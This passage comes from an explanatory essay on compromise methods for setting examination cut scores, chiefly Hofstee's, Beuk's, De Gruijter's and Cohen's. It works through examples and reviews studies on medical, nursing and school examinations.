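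Korte preferred to extend the line, because this breaks both the cut limit and the failure limit a little instead of breaking one of them badly. Korte also mentions resetting the limits or changing to another method. The wording of the questions, however, suggests using the lowest cut. The judges have said that they would stand by it even if no candidate reached it, so they have already accepted whatever failure rate it produces. On that reading, the invented board should use 50 and fail 38%. If the board finds this intolerable, its judges did not mean their answer about the lowest cut, and it would do better to show them the scores and ask again than to extend the line.

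The same reasoning applies when scores are unusually high. The judges have called 65 satisfactory even if everyone reaches it, so the cut should be 65, with 4% failing. To reach the minimum failure rate of 5%, the board would have to raise the cut to about 66.3 and fail people whose scores the judges had already approved. The board can avoid this problem by setting the minimum failure rate at zero, as Burr and colleagues do in describing the ordinary method. The line then reaches the horizontal axis, so the curve cannot pass beneath it.

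### Where the cut limits come from

Hofstee's questions about the cut are simple to ask, but a judge may have little idea how many marks to name. In the late 1980s, most licensing and certification programmes with a cut score at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the United States used procedures such as Angoff's or Nedelsky's. The ETS report *A Preliminary Investigation of Three Compromise Methods for Establishing Cut-Off Scores* (1987) identified Hofstee's method and two others as promising ways to combine judgments about the cut with pass rates.

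Korte's dissertation, from the same year, compared four ways of obtaining the cut limits. The setting was a Midwestern school district with about 20,000 pupils, which was introducing tests that pupils had to pass before they could graduate from high school. Several hundred pupils in grades 10 to 12 took each test in a trial, and more than 1,300 ninth-graders then took it for real. The cut limits came from the following sources:

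- **Direct estimates.** Teachers on a panel named the two scores themselves.
- **Angoff ratings at two levels.** The panel estimated the chance that a typical pupil at ninth-grade level would answer each question correctly, and then did the same for twelfth-grade level. The totals became the lowest and highest cuts.
- **Contrasting groups.** Class teachers sorted their own pupils into those who had mastered the skills, those who had not and those on the borderline. The average score of the non-masters became the lowest cut and that of the masters the highest.
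- **Borderline group.** The average score of the borderline pupils became the lowest cut, and a score some way above it, such as two standard deviations, became the highest.

The superintendent set the failure limits at 15% to 35% in reading and 15% to 49% in mathematics. These are the results for the pupils in the trial. An asterisk marks a line that Korte had to extend to meet the curve.

| Source of the cut limits | Reading: limits | Reading: cut and failure rate | Mathematics: limits | Mathematics: cut and failure rate |
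|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 15 to 25 | 19, 28% | 35 to 44 | 33*, 54% |
| Contrasting groups | 18 to 25 | 20, 31% | 22 to 37 | 28, 35% |
| Borderline group | 20 to 32 | 21, 35% | 29 to 45 | 32, 49% |
| Angoff ratings | 24 to 28 | 22*, 40% | 40 to 44 | 38*, 73% |

In reading, the limits differ widely but the cuts lie within three marks of each other. Korte concluded that the four sources gave statistically similar cuts, but that small differences between cuts produced large differences in failure rates. The second finding matters more to pupils, since the failure rate in mathematics ran from 35% to 73% depending on how the district had asked for the limits. Korte had hoped that a method with built-in failure limits would prevent such swings, but admitted that it had not.

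The Angoff limits caused the most trouble. They were only four marks apart, and on all three tests (the third covered reference skills) the line missed the curve. The panel seems to have overestimated the pupils. It expected a typical pupil at ninth-grade level to score 40 in mathematics, but the ninth-graders who took the test averaged 31.6. The two levels were also a poor choice for these skills, because pupils in higher grades scored only slightly better than those in lower grades.

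The direct estimates took the least work but came from very few people, with only four teachers giving them for the reading test. Those teachers nearly agreed on the highest cut, with answers from 25 to 27, but their answers for the lowest cut ranged from 10 to 22. The two group methods had a different weakness, because the teachers classed only 67 of the tested pupils as non-masters in reading and only 47 in mathematics.

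Korte also varied the failure limits while keeping the cut limits fixed. With the contrasting-groups cut limits in mathematics, failure limits as different as 0% to 100%, 25% to 40% and 40% to 60% moved the cut only between 28 and 32, which Korte reported as robustness. But 35% of the trial group failed at 28 and 49% at 32, so a shift of a few marks can still change the result for many people near the cut.

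### A version for papers that vary in difficulty

Hofstee's limits don't change when an exam turns out to be harder than the judges expected, so the method only partly corrects for difficulty. Burr and colleagues argue that successive cohorts of medical students differ less than their exams do. They wanted a fuller correction that didn't need a panel of judges, so they used the cohort's median score to set the pass mark.

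In their version, the line starts at a cut score of 0 with 100% failing. It ends at 0% failing, with the cut score at the lower of 60% and 20 percentage points below the median. Failure limits of 0% and 100% allow any failure rate, and they guarantee that the line and the curve cross.

Their worked example is a module that 29 students took. The median was 78%, so the line ended at a cut of 58%. It crossed the curve at 52.83%, which they rounded down to 52% in the students' favour. Two students, both with 50%, failed. The university's official pass mark is 40%, so they rescaled everyone's marks to turn 52% into 40%. They drew a second line for top marks, from ten marks above the median or 85%, whichever was lower, to 100%. This gave a boundary of 88% for first-class work.

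On the invented examination the median is 68.5, so the line ends at 48.5. The cut is 46.1 and 4.9% of candidates fail. If every score drops by five marks, the median and the end of the line also drop by five, the cut falls by 4.8 marks to 41.3, and 5.1% fail. Under the original method, the cut fell by 2.7 marks. This version is in practice a relative standard, so its use depends on evidence that cohorts are stable.

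This behaviour also weakens one of the claims that Burr and colleagues make for their method. They argue that if students agreed to do badly, the weakest would suffer, because the line slopes so that the proportion failing rises as the cut falls. That is true of Hofstee's fixed line, where a loss of five marks raised the failure rate from 18.2% to 22.7%. But in their version the line moves too, and on the invented scores the failure rate rises by only 0.2 of a percentage point. Their other argument, that a large class is unlikely to organise such a thing, is better.

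Burr and colleagues chose the distance of 20 marks to reproduce past failure rates. In earlier years, usually no more than 5% of students, and at most 10%, had failed a module, which the staff thought acceptable. For the same reason, Burr and colleagues used 10 marks below the median for a master's course and 15 for final-year clinical papers. The line itself has no effective failure limits, but the choice of distance depended on a judgment about acceptable failure rates.

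They tested the method on ten undergraduate modules from a single year, comparing it with an older procedure that deducts marks for guessing and then applies a fixed pass mark. The median failure rate was 2.3% with the new method and 3.25% with the old, and the new method's rate varied less between modules. They also compared it with Ebel's procedure on ten final-year papers, each taken by more than 300 students, and found no significant difference in pass marks or in the number of failures. However, a test on only ten papers could easily miss a difference of a mark or two.

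Burr and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9998 between students' marks under the two methods on a first-year module. This means little, because each method only rescales the same raw marks, so the results would correlate almost perfectly wherever the cuts lay. A more informative comparison is the number of students who would have failed, which was one of the 262 under Ebel's cut and three under the modified Hofstee cut.

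The method doesn't apply to resits. For these, Burr and colleagues suggest building the exam from old questions and setting the standard from earlier cohorts' results on them.

### Comparisons on Korean licensing examinations

South Korea's licensing examinations for health professions have long used a fixed pass mark of 60%, and researchers there have compared Hofstee's method with other possible replacements for that mark. In the study of radiological technologists by Park and colleagues, six professors spent a day setting pass marks for the December 2016 examination, which had 250 questions and 2,622 candidates. They used the Angoff, Ebel, Hofstee and bookmark methods. In the bookmark method, judges work through the questions from easiest to hardest and mark the last one that a barely competent candidate should get right.

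| Method | Cut score, out of 100 | Candidates failing |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.27 | 37.0% |
| Ebel | 62.2 | 20.3% |
| Bookmark | 64.49 | 22.6% |
| Hofstee | 62 | 20.3% |

The lowest and highest cuts that the six judges called acceptable averaged 52.83 and 70, so their own Angoff cut was above their upper limit. Park and colleagues point out that the judges made their Angoff estimates without any data on how hard the questions had been for examinees. Many panels revise their estimates when they see such data.

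The Hofstee cut was close to the existing pass mark of 60, but this is weak evidence that either is right. The judges were national examiners who knew the pass mark, and they had to state acceptable scores and failure rates directly, so an examiner with no strong opinion could give answers near the familiar ones. The Hofstee session took only half an hour, compared with four and a half hours for the Angoff and Ebel ratings. But it came last that day, after the judges had read every exam question closely, and a panel that met only to answer Hofstee's four questions might answer them differently.

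Park, Yim and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, asked 15 professors to set cut scores for three years of medical licensing examination papers. The professors' average Hofstee limits were 56.2% to 69.5% for the cut score and 4.0% to 10.2% for the failure rate.

| Paper | Modified Angoff | Modified Ebel | Hofstee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 63.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% |
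| 2018 | 62.0% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| 2019 | 65.1% | 65.7% | 65.8% |

The Hofstee cut varied by almost six percentage points over the three years, about twice as much as the Angoff cut and more than four times as much as the Ebel cut. It varied this much because the limits produce a very flat line, which falls by only 6.2 percentage points of failures across 13.3 points of score. A flat line lets the cut follow the candidates' scores, and the failure rates on it at these three cuts are about 7.5%, 4.8% and 5.7%. We can't tell from the three sets of cuts whether the 2018 paper was easier than the 2017 one or the 2018 candidates were better prepared. If the paper was easier, a higher cut was right, and the Angoff judges missed the change when they lowered theirs. If the candidates were better prepared, the Hofstee cut penalised them for it.

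*Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (Kim, Kang and Park, 2022) describes a pilot on the 2022 medical exam paper in which the judges answered Hofstee's questions twice. Fourteen judges also rated 320 questions with a simplified form of Angoff's procedure, deciding only whether a barely competent candidate would get each question right or wrong. They did this in five rounds, with discussion and information about candidates' results. The failure rate among the 3,305 candidates was 4.9% at the final Angoff cut of 198 marks, 6.7% at the second Hofstee cut of 204, and 3.4% at the conventional cut of 60%, or 192 marks.

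Much of the six-mark gap comes from timing. The judges answered Hofstee's questions before the rating began, which gave a cut of 208, and again after the second Angoff round, which gave 204. The Angoff cut was 217 after the first round, 206 after the second, and 198 after three more. So when the judges last answered Hofstee's questions, the Angoff cut was two marks higher than the Hofstee cut. Nobody knows whether the Hofstee cut would also have kept falling, and Kim and colleagues call for research on how many rounds the method needs.

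Their title raises the possibility of using each method independently, but the pilot is not a good test of that because the same people supplied both sets of judgments, and they had seen the estimated pass rates by the second Hofstee round. A separate panel that answered only the four questions would have allowed a fairer comparison.

### Hofstee's answers as a check on another cut

Some boards use the four answers to check a cut set in another way. McLachlan, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, describe Hofstee's method as a safety net for an Angoff cut that fails a "reality check". Examiners for the second part of the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying examination, a practical test for doctors, set the cut with the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods, then used Hofstee's method to consider its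 effects. Park and colleagues, who report the Canadian practice in their radiological study, similarly recommend setting the cut in Korea with a modified Angoff or Ebel procedure, then checking whether the cut and its failure rate fall within the judges' limits.

For this purpose the board only has to compare the proposed cut and its failure rate with the four answers. It doesn't need the straight line, so the objection that the line is arbitrary no longer applies. It also isn't a problem if the line and the curve don't cross, because the board already has a cut and learns only that this cut must break one of the limits.

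The check is coarse. Any cut between the radiological limits of 52.83 and 70, a range of about 17 marks, would have passed, and the Angoff cut fell outside them by little more than one mark. The check is also useful only if the judges give their limits before they learn the proposed cut, since a panel that has just spent a day arriving at 71 may well decide that 72 is acceptable.

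## The methods of Beuk, De Gruijter and Cohen

Hofstee's judges give a range for the cut score and a range for the failure rate. In 1984 Beuk, another Dutch researcher, published a method in which judges give a single figure for each, and how much they disagree determines the trade-off between the two. De Gruijter reviewed both methods in 1985 and added his own, in which judges also state how unsure they are. Mills and Melican covered all three in *A Preliminary Investigation of Three Compromise Methods for Establishing Cut-Off Scores* while further research was under way, and in 1996 Cizek found little work comparing them. Cohen's method, from 2010, uses no judges.

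### Beuk's line through two averages

Each judge gives the percentage of marks a candidate should need to pass and the percentage of candidates expected to pass. The board calculates the mean and standard deviation of the answers to each question. The standard deviations measure how much the judges disagree.

Suppose the judges of the invented examination on average require 65 marks and expect 85% of candidates to pass, with standard deviations of 5 marks and 10 percentage points. According to the failure-rate curve, 38% of candidates score below 65, so a cut of 65 would pass only 62%, and the two averages can't both be met.

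Beuk's solution uses a graph with the cut on the horizontal axis and the pass rate on the vertical axis. The curve of actual pass rates is the failure-rate curve turned upside down, so it slopes downwards. The board marks the point where the two averages meet, here 65 marks and 85%, and draws a line through it. If the averages are c̄ and p̄ and the standard deviations are s_c and s_p, the line is

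p = p̄ + (s_p / s_c) × (c − c̄)

With the invented figures this becomes p = 85 + 2 × (c − 65). The line is at 75% for a cut of 60, just below the 76% who would pass, and at 77% for a cut of 61, above the 73.2% who would pass. Between 60 and 65 the actual pass rate is 76 − 2.8 × (c − 60), and setting this equal to the line gives a cut of 60.2, with 75.4% passing.

The line slopes upwards so that the judges give way on both figures. They give up 4.8 marks, from 65 to 60.2, and 9.6 percentage points, from 85% to 75.4%. Each concession is 0.96 of a standard deviation. Beuk's method always makes the two concessions equal when measured in standard deviations.

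Hofstee's line stops at the judges' limits and can miss the curve. Beuk's line has no ends, so it always crosses the curve, unless the judges agree completely on both the cut and the pass rate, which leaves the slope undefined. If they agree only on the cut, the line is vertical and the cut stays at 65. If they agree only on the pass rate, the line is horizontal and the method becomes a quota.

The crossing isn't always a good cut, though. Suppose every score on the invented examination is 20 marks higher, so that 96% of candidates reach 65. More people pass than the judges expected, and Beuk's line now leads upwards, to a cut of 68.9. About 3% of candidates then fail with scores that the judges, on average, called sufficient. Hofstee's method has a similar problem when it fails people above the highest acceptable cut. A board could avoid this problem by using Beuk's line only to lower a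 cut, but it would then correct panels that are too strict and never those that are too lenient.

The second question is also somewhat ambiguous. Cizek describes the answer as the pass rate that judges expect, while Korte describes it as the rate they prefer. A judge may predict that 85% will pass but believe that only 70% deserve to. The method needs the judge's view of what the pass rate should be, because a prediction is no reason to move the cut towards it.

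### Disagreement as a weight

If the invented judges had agreed more closely about the cut, with a standard deviation of 2 marks instead of 5, the slope would rise from 2 to 5. The cut would be 62.1 marks and 70.3% would pass. The averages would be the same, but the result would be closer to the required 65 marks and further from the expected 85%.

The more the judges agree on one figure relative to the other, the less the method moves it. Only the ratio of the two standard deviations matters, so the overall level of disagreement has no effect. A panel with standard deviations of 1 mark and 2 percentage points gets the same cut score as one with 10 marks and 20 percentage points, provided that their averages match.

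De Gruijter objects, in a passage Korte quotes, that judges can agree without being certain. Committee members may have similar ideas about the failure rate but know from experience not to trust the exact figure. They would then prefer a more absolute standard, but Beuk's method would give them a more relative one. On the invented examination, suppose that nearly all the judges had said 85% because that was last year's pass rate, so that the standard deviation was 3 percentage points instead of 10. The cut would fall by two and a half marks, to 57.7.

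Outlying judges also affect the weight. O'Neill, Marks and Reynolds (2005), in *Re-Evaluating the NCLEX-RN Passing Standard*, describe the use of Beuk's method in the examination that licenses registered nurses in the United States. They weren't authorised to publish the panel's real figures, so they made up similar ones. Nine nurses rated 300 questions with a version of Angoff's procedure. The nurses also estimated the percentage of first-time, US-educated candidates who were not competent to practise, which is better than asking for an expected pass rate. Their average cut was 58% of the questions, which about 67% of these candidates would reach, but their competence estimates implied that 78.9% were competent. The reported Beuk cut was 166 questions, or 55%, and would pass 78.2%.

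Two of the nurses wanted cuts of 206 and 207 correct answers, while the other seven wanted between 159 and 176. Without those two, the standard deviation of the cuts drops from about 19 questions to about 7. Under Beuk's rule, the two severe judges raise the average cut but also increase the spread, which reduces the weight on the panel's cut. Hofstee's method makes no such adjustment. Korte reports that Mills and Melican once used the highest and lowest Angoff totals on a panel as Hofstee's limits for the cut, and objects that this lets the most extreme judges set the limits. With these nurses, the limits would be 159 and 207.

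The published cut of 166 doesn't quite follow from Beuk's rule. The nurses' nine estimates of the incompetent share ranged from 5% to 50% and averaged 21.1%, which implies a slope of about 1.9 or more. A line that steep would meet the curve nearer 169 questions. The discrepancy may come from the figures, which are invented, but a board shouldn't use the example to check its arithmetic.

The examination's governing board considered the Beuk cut alongside past pass rates and surveys of employers and educators. It chose a more lenient standard, which it expected 84% of first-time, US-educated candidates to reach. ICE's *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* likewise lists Hofstee's and Beuk's methods as supplemental.

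A board can ask judges whether they want the weights that Beuk's slope gives to their judgments. In *A Critical Look into the Beuk Standard‐Setting Method*, Wyse (2020) asked panelists for the usual percentage correct and pass rate, and for an importance weight for each. In several cases the slope implied a noticeably different emphasis from the one the panelists had assigned. Wyse then used the panelists' weights to calculate alternative cuts in two ways, one of which could move the cut further than the other. He recommended that boards collect importance weights whenever they use Beuk's method.

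This supports De Gruijter's objection with evidence from actual panels. Stated weights aren't necessarily easy to use, though, because a board still has to turn them into a slope. Under one simple convention, equal weights would mean giving up one mark for each percentage point of pass rate. On the invented examination, the slope would then be 1, the cut 58.7 and the pass rate 78.7%. If the judges gave the cut four times as much weight, the slope would be 4, the cut 61.6 and the pass rate 71.5%. The convention is arbitrary, since a mark and a percentage point aren't naturally equal, but the judges can see it and reject it. Few judges would guess that in Beuk's method their disagreements set the slope.

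### De Gruijter's ellipse

De Gruijter's own method replaces disagreement with stated uncertainty. As Korte describes it, each judge names an ideal cut, c₀, and the failure rate that should go with it, f₀. The judge then estimates how uncertain each figure is, which gives u_c in marks and u_f in percentage points. The ratio r = u_f / u_c does the work that the ratio of standard deviations does for Beuk, in the formula

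r² × (c − c₀)² + (f − f₀)² = d²

For any value of d, the combinations of cut and failure rate that satisfy this equation form an ellipse centred on the ideal. The board starts with a small ellipse and enlarges it until it touches the failure-rate curve, and the point of contact gives the cut.

This finds the possible result closest to the ideal, measuring each distance in units of uncertainty. Dividing the left side by u_f² shows why, since it gives ((c − c₀)/u_c)² + ((f − f₀)/u_f)². For a judge who is unsure of the cut by 5 marks and of the failure rate by 10 percentage points, moving the cut by 5 marks counts as much as moving the failure rate by 10 percentage points.

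This example reuses Beuk's first set of figures. The ideal cut is 65, with an uncertainty of 5 marks, and the ideal failure rate is 15%, with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, so r is 2. The table shows the sum for three cuts near the answer.

| Cut | Failure rate | 4 × (c − 65)² + (f − 15)² |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 22% | 144 + 49 = 193 |
| 60 | 24% | 100 + 81 = 181 |
| 61 | 26.8% | 64 + 139.2 = 203.2 |

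The minimum is at a cut of 60, almost the same as Beuk's 60.2, and 24% fail at that cut. If the uncertainty about the cut is only 2 marks, De Gruijter's cut rises to 63.0 and Beuk's to 62.1.

The two methods differ because De Gruijter's takes account of how much lowering the cut reduces the failure rate. Suppose the ideal cut would fail g percentage points too many, and the curve near it rises by s percentage points per mark. Beuk's method lowers the cut by g/(s + r) marks, and De Gruijter's by g × s/(s² + r²). In the second case g is 23, s is 2.8 and r is 5, which gives 2.9 marks for Beuk and 2.0 for De Gruijter. Where the curve is nearly flat, lowering the cut lets hardly anyone else pass. De Gruijter's method then leaves the cut almost where it was, while Beuk's still lowers it by nearly g/r marks. De Gruijter's result seems better, because lowering the standard by several marks achieves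 little if almost no more candidates pass.

De Gruijter's questions are hard to answer in practice. Korte thought the procedure too complex for the people who set standards or use them, and preferred Hofstee's. Judges who can say that 65 marks are enough may not know whether they are unsure by 3 marks or 8. In the invented example, a judge who writes down 2 marks instead of 5 moves the cut by three marks, without necessarily knowing any more about what candidates need. As with Beuk's method, only the ratio affects the cut, so a judge who is very unsure of both figures can get the same cut as one who is fairly confident of both. An easy paper can also push the cut above the ideal. If every score in the example were 20 marks higher, De Gruijter's method would set the cut at 66.9 instead of the ideal 65.

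### Cohen's share of the best score

Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten proposed a compromise that avoids the cost of a panel because it needs only the candidates' scores. Now known as Cohen's method, it judges how hard the exam was from the score at the 95th percentile, which 95% of candidates fall below. If the best students are about equally good every year, a drop in their score means a harder exam. The pass mark is 60% of the 95th-percentile score, with a correction for guessing.

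On the invented examination the 95th-percentile score is 87. Without the correction, the cut is 0.6 × 87 = 52.2, and 10.6% of candidates fail.

The correction has a large effect. On questions with four options, someone who knows nothing can expect 25% from guessing, so the scale of actual knowledge runs from 25 upwards. If C is the score expected from guessing and P is the 95th-percentile score, the formula is

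cut = C + 0.6 × (P − C)

This gives a pass mark of 25 + 0.6 × 62 = 62.2, and 30.2% of candidates fail. The correction for guessing always adds 40% of the guessing score, here ten marks. It nearly triples the number of failures on this examination, so a faculty that reports only that it used "60% of the best score" omits an important detail by not saying whether it corrected for guessing.

The formula corrects fully for difficulty only if a hard paper reduces every score in proportion. If each candidate keeps 90% of the marks they would have earned above the guessing level, the cut moves in the same proportion and everyone's result is unchanged. But if a harder paper takes five marks off every score, the cut falls by only three, and some candidates who would have passed the easier paper fail.

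When Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten applied the method to the 52 Groningen tests, it reduced the very wide variation in failure rates that the fixed cut had produced. They also reported less variation in cuts, which must mean less than under a relative standard such as Maastricht's, because a fixed cut doesn't vary. The narrower spread of failure rates is an improvement only if the tests differed mainly in difficulty.

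Taylor (2012), in *Development of a modified Cohen method of standard setting*, criticises Cohen's method on two grounds. The correction for guessing makes results depend partly on students' attitudes to risk, and the share of 60% seems to come from the old fixed pass mark. Taylor dropped the correction and derived a new share from three examinations for which an Angoff panel had already set the cut. On a scale where each panel's cut was 50%, the 90th-percentile students scored 76%, 76% and 78%. Dividing 50 by the average of 76.7 gives 0.65, so the modified cut is 65% of the 90th-percentile score. The method thus takes an absolute standard from the Angoff judges once and uses the best students' scores to apply it to later papers. On the invented examination, this version gives a cut of 54.2 and fails 13.0% of students.

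Taylor moved the reference point in Cohen's method from the 95th to the 90th percentile after examining score curves for two cohorts in each of 16 first- and second-year modules at one medical school. In 22 of the 32 curves, the sharpest bend fell between those two percentiles, which suggests that the very best students respond to a hard paper differently from everyone else.

The failure rate also depends on the rest of the score distribution. In one of Taylor's illustrations, two examinations have the same 95th-percentile score and therefore the same cut of 56%, but 47% of students fail one and 23% fail the other. The 95th-percentile score can't show how far behind the other students are, or whether they are behind because they know less or because the paper spreads scores out more.

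Compared with a fixed pass mark of 50%, the modified method lowered the failure rate in 27 of the 32 modules. It also reduced the variation in failure rates between modules in three of the four combinations of year and cohort. Lower pass marks may explain some of that reduction, since failure rates have less room to vary when they are all close to zero. A comparison with a fixed pass mark that failed the same number of students overall would have been more convincing.

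### When the best students change

In Cohen's method, the cut for everyone depends on the scores of a few top candidates. Suppose the top tenth of candidates on the invented examination do five marks better and nobody else's score changes. The 95th-percentile score rises from 87 to 92, and the uncorrected cut rises from 52.2 to 55.2. In a group of 1,000, about 38 more candidates fail, although neither the paper nor their answers have changed. With the correction for guessing, the cut rises to 65.2 and about 85 more fail. If the top group is weaker, the cut falls and some candidates pass who would otherwise have failed.

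Taylor looked for such changes by following 59 multiple-choice questions that the school used in three successive years. The 90th-percentile score on them was 86%, 86% and 88%. A two-point difference moves the modified cut by 1.3 marks, which is tolerable for most purposes. The cohorts had about 370 students, and Taylor warns that smaller cohorts need their own check. In a class of 40, the 95th-percentile score can depend on one or two students.

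Results from Leeds are less reassuring. *Setting standards in knowledge assessments* (Homer and Darling, 2016) compared two successive fourth-year medical examinations with 50 questions in common. The cohorts, 293 students in 2014 and 274 in 2015, were large and similarly selected, which ought to suit the method. But the 90th-percentile score rose from 74.2% to 79.6%, which on Cohen's assumption means the second paper was easier. To compare the methods, Homer and Darling chose the share of the 90th-percentile score that reproduced the school's existing cut in 2014. The same share would have raised the cut by about four percentage points in 2015.

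The common questions showed that this would have been a mistake. Equating showed that the second paper was about as hard as the first, or very slightly harder, and that the 2015 students were better on average. The school's usual cut, which judges set with Ebel's method, was 55.6% in 2014 and 55.0% in 2015, almost exactly what equating required. The weakest students were no better than the year before, and 25 fell below the Ebel cut, compared with 22 in 2014. Cohen's method would have held these students to a harder standard because their classmates were better.

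Homer and Darling acknowledge that eleven of the 50 common questions had changed in difficulty between the years, and that the Rasch model did not fit the data well overall. But the main results held when they left out those questions, and a different equating method gave similar results. Two cohorts can't show how often a change this large happens. Homer and Darling mention a new curriculum, introduced in 2010, as a possible but speculative cause. A school that has just changed its teaching has particular reason not to assume that its best students are the same as last year's.

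Reusing some questions would detect the problem, but a faculty that does this has most of what it needs for equating. Cohen's method is most useful when a faculty has no common questions and no money for a panel, but then the faculty also can't check the method's main assumption. Taylor notes that Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten recommend the method for relatively low-stakes tests, and the Leeds result is a good reason to limit it to those.

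### The results side by side

The table gives each method's result on the invented examination. The last column shows the cut if every score is five marks lower.

| Method | Inputs | What sets the weights | Cut | Failure rate | Cut after a five-mark drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstee | Cuts of 50 to 65, failure rates of 5% to 30% | Widths of the two ranges | 57.1 | 18.2% | 54.4 |
| Beuk | Average cut 65, average pass rate 85%, standard deviations 5 and 10 | Disagreement among judges | 60.2 | 24.6% | 57.3 |
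| De Gruijter | Ideal cut 65, ideal failure rate 15%, uncertainties 5 and 10 | Stated uncertainty | 60.0 | 24.0% | 56.3 |
| Cohen, no correction | 95th-percentile score of 87 | The chosen share, 60% | 52.2 | 10.6% | 49.2 |
| Cohen, corrected for guessing | The same score, with 25% from guessing | The chosen share and the guessing score | 62.2 | 30.2% | 59.2 |

Hofstee's cut is three marks below Beuk's mainly because the invented judges gave different answers. The midpoint of Hofstee's ranges is a cut of 57.5 with 17.5% failing, while Beuk's judges wanted a cut of 65 with 15% failing. If Beuk's judges had averaged a cut of 57.5 and a pass rate of 82.5%, with standard deviations in the ratio 1.67 to 1, their line and cut would have matched Hofstee's. A board choosing between these two methods should therefore consider the geometry less important than which questions its judges can answer well.

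## When acceptable pass rates should influence a standard

Hofstee's and Beuk's methods need a failure or pass rate from each judge, but nobody asks the judges why they chose it. One judge who would tolerate 20% failing may believe that at least 80% of the candidates are competent, so a higher failure rate would suggest that the cut was wrong. Another may worry that hospitals would run short of doctors if more failed. A third may know that there are posts for only 80% of the candidates. Only the first judge is using the failure rate as evidence of whether the cut marks the right level of competence, while the other two are reasoning from consequences and scarcity.

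### A pass rate as evidence

Panels sometimes set implausible pass marks. Schoon, Gullion and Ferrara, whom Shepard quotes, reported that expert committees using Ebel's and Nedelsky's methods often chose pass marks that would have failed more than half the candidates. All these candidates had completed accredited programmes and worked in the field under close supervision. The researchers thought the great majority were competent to start practising. If they were right, the committees had misjudged either the difficulty of the questions or how much a new practitioner needs to know.

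This kind of evidence can be strong. Suppose supervisors' reports indicate that 90% of the candidates in the invented examination are competent, and a panel sets the cut at 65, which fails 38%. Even if every incompetent candidate fails, 28% of all candidates are competent and fail too, and they make up nearly three-quarters of the failures. The board therefore has to doubt either the reports or the cut.

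A sudden change in the pass rate can also be evidence that a standard was misjudged. No More Marking's *Can criterion referencing work* describes a dramatic fall in pass rates from one year to the next when New Zealand adopted a strongly criterion-referenced system about 20 years ago. The country's pupils are unlikely to have lost so much knowledge in a year. More likely, the examiners had misjudged how hard the new criteria would be to meet.

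A very high pass rate is harder to interpret. In New Jersey, the contrasting-groups method produced a cut score that every pupil reached on an eleventh-grade mathematics test. Koffler, who reported the result, considered it unacceptable for a programme meant to identify incompetent pupils. But the weakest pupils may already have dropped out of school, which would make the pass rate weaker evidence that the cut score was too low.

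The evidence therefore has to come from outside the examination. Last year's pass rate adds little if nobody checked last year's cut score. Records of safe practice are better, but they cover only people who were allowed to practise, so they can't show how people who failed would have performed.

This kind of evidence justifies correcting the cut but not setting a permanent quota. A board that learns its cut was too high for one paper can lower it, then carry the new cut forward by equating. If a weaker group later fails more often, the original evidence doesn't justify lowering the cut again.

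Shepard defends California's early-leaving examination on similar grounds. The 50th-percentile cut came from a representative sample of seniors and didn't depend on who took the examination on a given day. If a panel had set an absolute cut that fell at the 75th percentile, it would have defeated the law's purpose of letting students who knew the essentials leave early. A cut at the 15th percentile would have raised fears that students were leaving without enough schooling. In either case, the percentile would have been a reason to reconsider the panel's judgment.

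### Costs of failing too many

Georgia officials designed a teacher certification test to cover only minimal content. They set the lowest pass mark they thought defensible, then reduced it by three standard errors of measurement (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score). The state was short of teachers, and too few candidates passed to meet the demand. The officials replaced the standard with one that would pass about as many teachers as they wanted.

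This account, which Shepard takes from Rentz, gives no sign that the officials had found a mistake about what teachers needed to know. They may still have been right to lower the cut score, because a class may be better off with a weak teacher than with none. But lowering it changed what the certificate guaranteed, and schools that relied on the certificate needed to know that.

The consequences of passing or failing candidates can move a cut without changing the definition of competence. Suppose that passing an incompetent candidate does four times as much harm as failing a competent one. If p is the probability that a candidate with a given score is competent, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − p) from passing the candidate and p from failing them. Passing is better when p is above 4/5, or 80%. If a shortage doubles the harm of failing a competent candidate, passing is better when p is above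 4/6, or about 67%, so the cut falls even though the board's beliefs about each candidate's competence are the same.

Glass reviewed statistical methods that weigh the two errors like this and objected that the weights are a matter of judgment, because someone has to compare the harm of passing a student who will later drop out of college with the harm of failing one who would have graduated. Wiliam (2020), in *Assessing authentic tasks*, makes a related point using measurement theorist Samuel Messick's distinction between the evidential and consequential bases of an assessment. Arguments about consequences involve values, while arguments about what a score means need not. A testing specialist can estimate how many teachers a cut will exclude, but has no special authority to decide how many vacant posts are acceptable.

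Consequences can also be a reason to raise a cut score. Hofstee argued against setting the minimum failure rate at zero because the next group of students would quickly adapt to such leniency. Jason Millman, another measurement specialist, suggested that schools consider the cost of remedial teaching when they adjust a standard. An AI developer reasons from consequences when it argues that restricting its own model achieves little if rivals release equally capable ones.

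### A fixed number of places

Suppose 1,000 people take the invented examination and there are 150 training places. If the places go to the highest scorers, the cut is about 80.6. With 400 places it would be 71.6. The nine-mark difference comes only from the number of places. A candidate who scores 75 would fail with 150 places and pass with 400, though equally competent in both cases.

A relative standard is the obvious choice here because the board has to compare candidates with each other. In Shepard's classroom example, a teacher may move a pupil who is between two reading levels up or down to keep the groups at a manageable size, without implying that the pupil's reading has changed.

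The board can avoid describing everyone who misses a place as having failed to reach the required competence if it decides separately who is qualified and who gets a place. If it considers 60 marks sufficient, 760 of the 1,000 candidates are qualified, and the best 150 of them get places. The other 610 can apply again or go elsewhere without a record of failure. If there are more places than qualified candidates, a board that lowers the cut below 60 to fill them is reasoning from consequences, as Georgia did, and not from a shortage of places.

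### The same number for different reasons

Hofstee recognised that a pass mark rests on both cognitive and political premises. Evidence about competence is a cognitive premise, while decisions about staffing and places are mainly political. Beuk also wrote that setting standards is only partly a problem of measurement. But both men's formulas combine the judges' figures without recording which kind of premise each figure came from.

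Concerns about staffing can affect the cut without anyone noticing. In the invented example of Hofstee's method, the judges would tolerate at most 30% failing, and the cut was 57.1. Suppose half of them chose 30% only because they feared a staff shortage, and would otherwise have accepted 50%. Without that fear, the average limit would have been 40%, which would have raised the cut to 58.3 and the failure rate from 18.2% to 20.6%. About 24 candidates in every 1,000 therefore pass because of concerns about staffing, but the board may think the cut is based on a judgment about competence.

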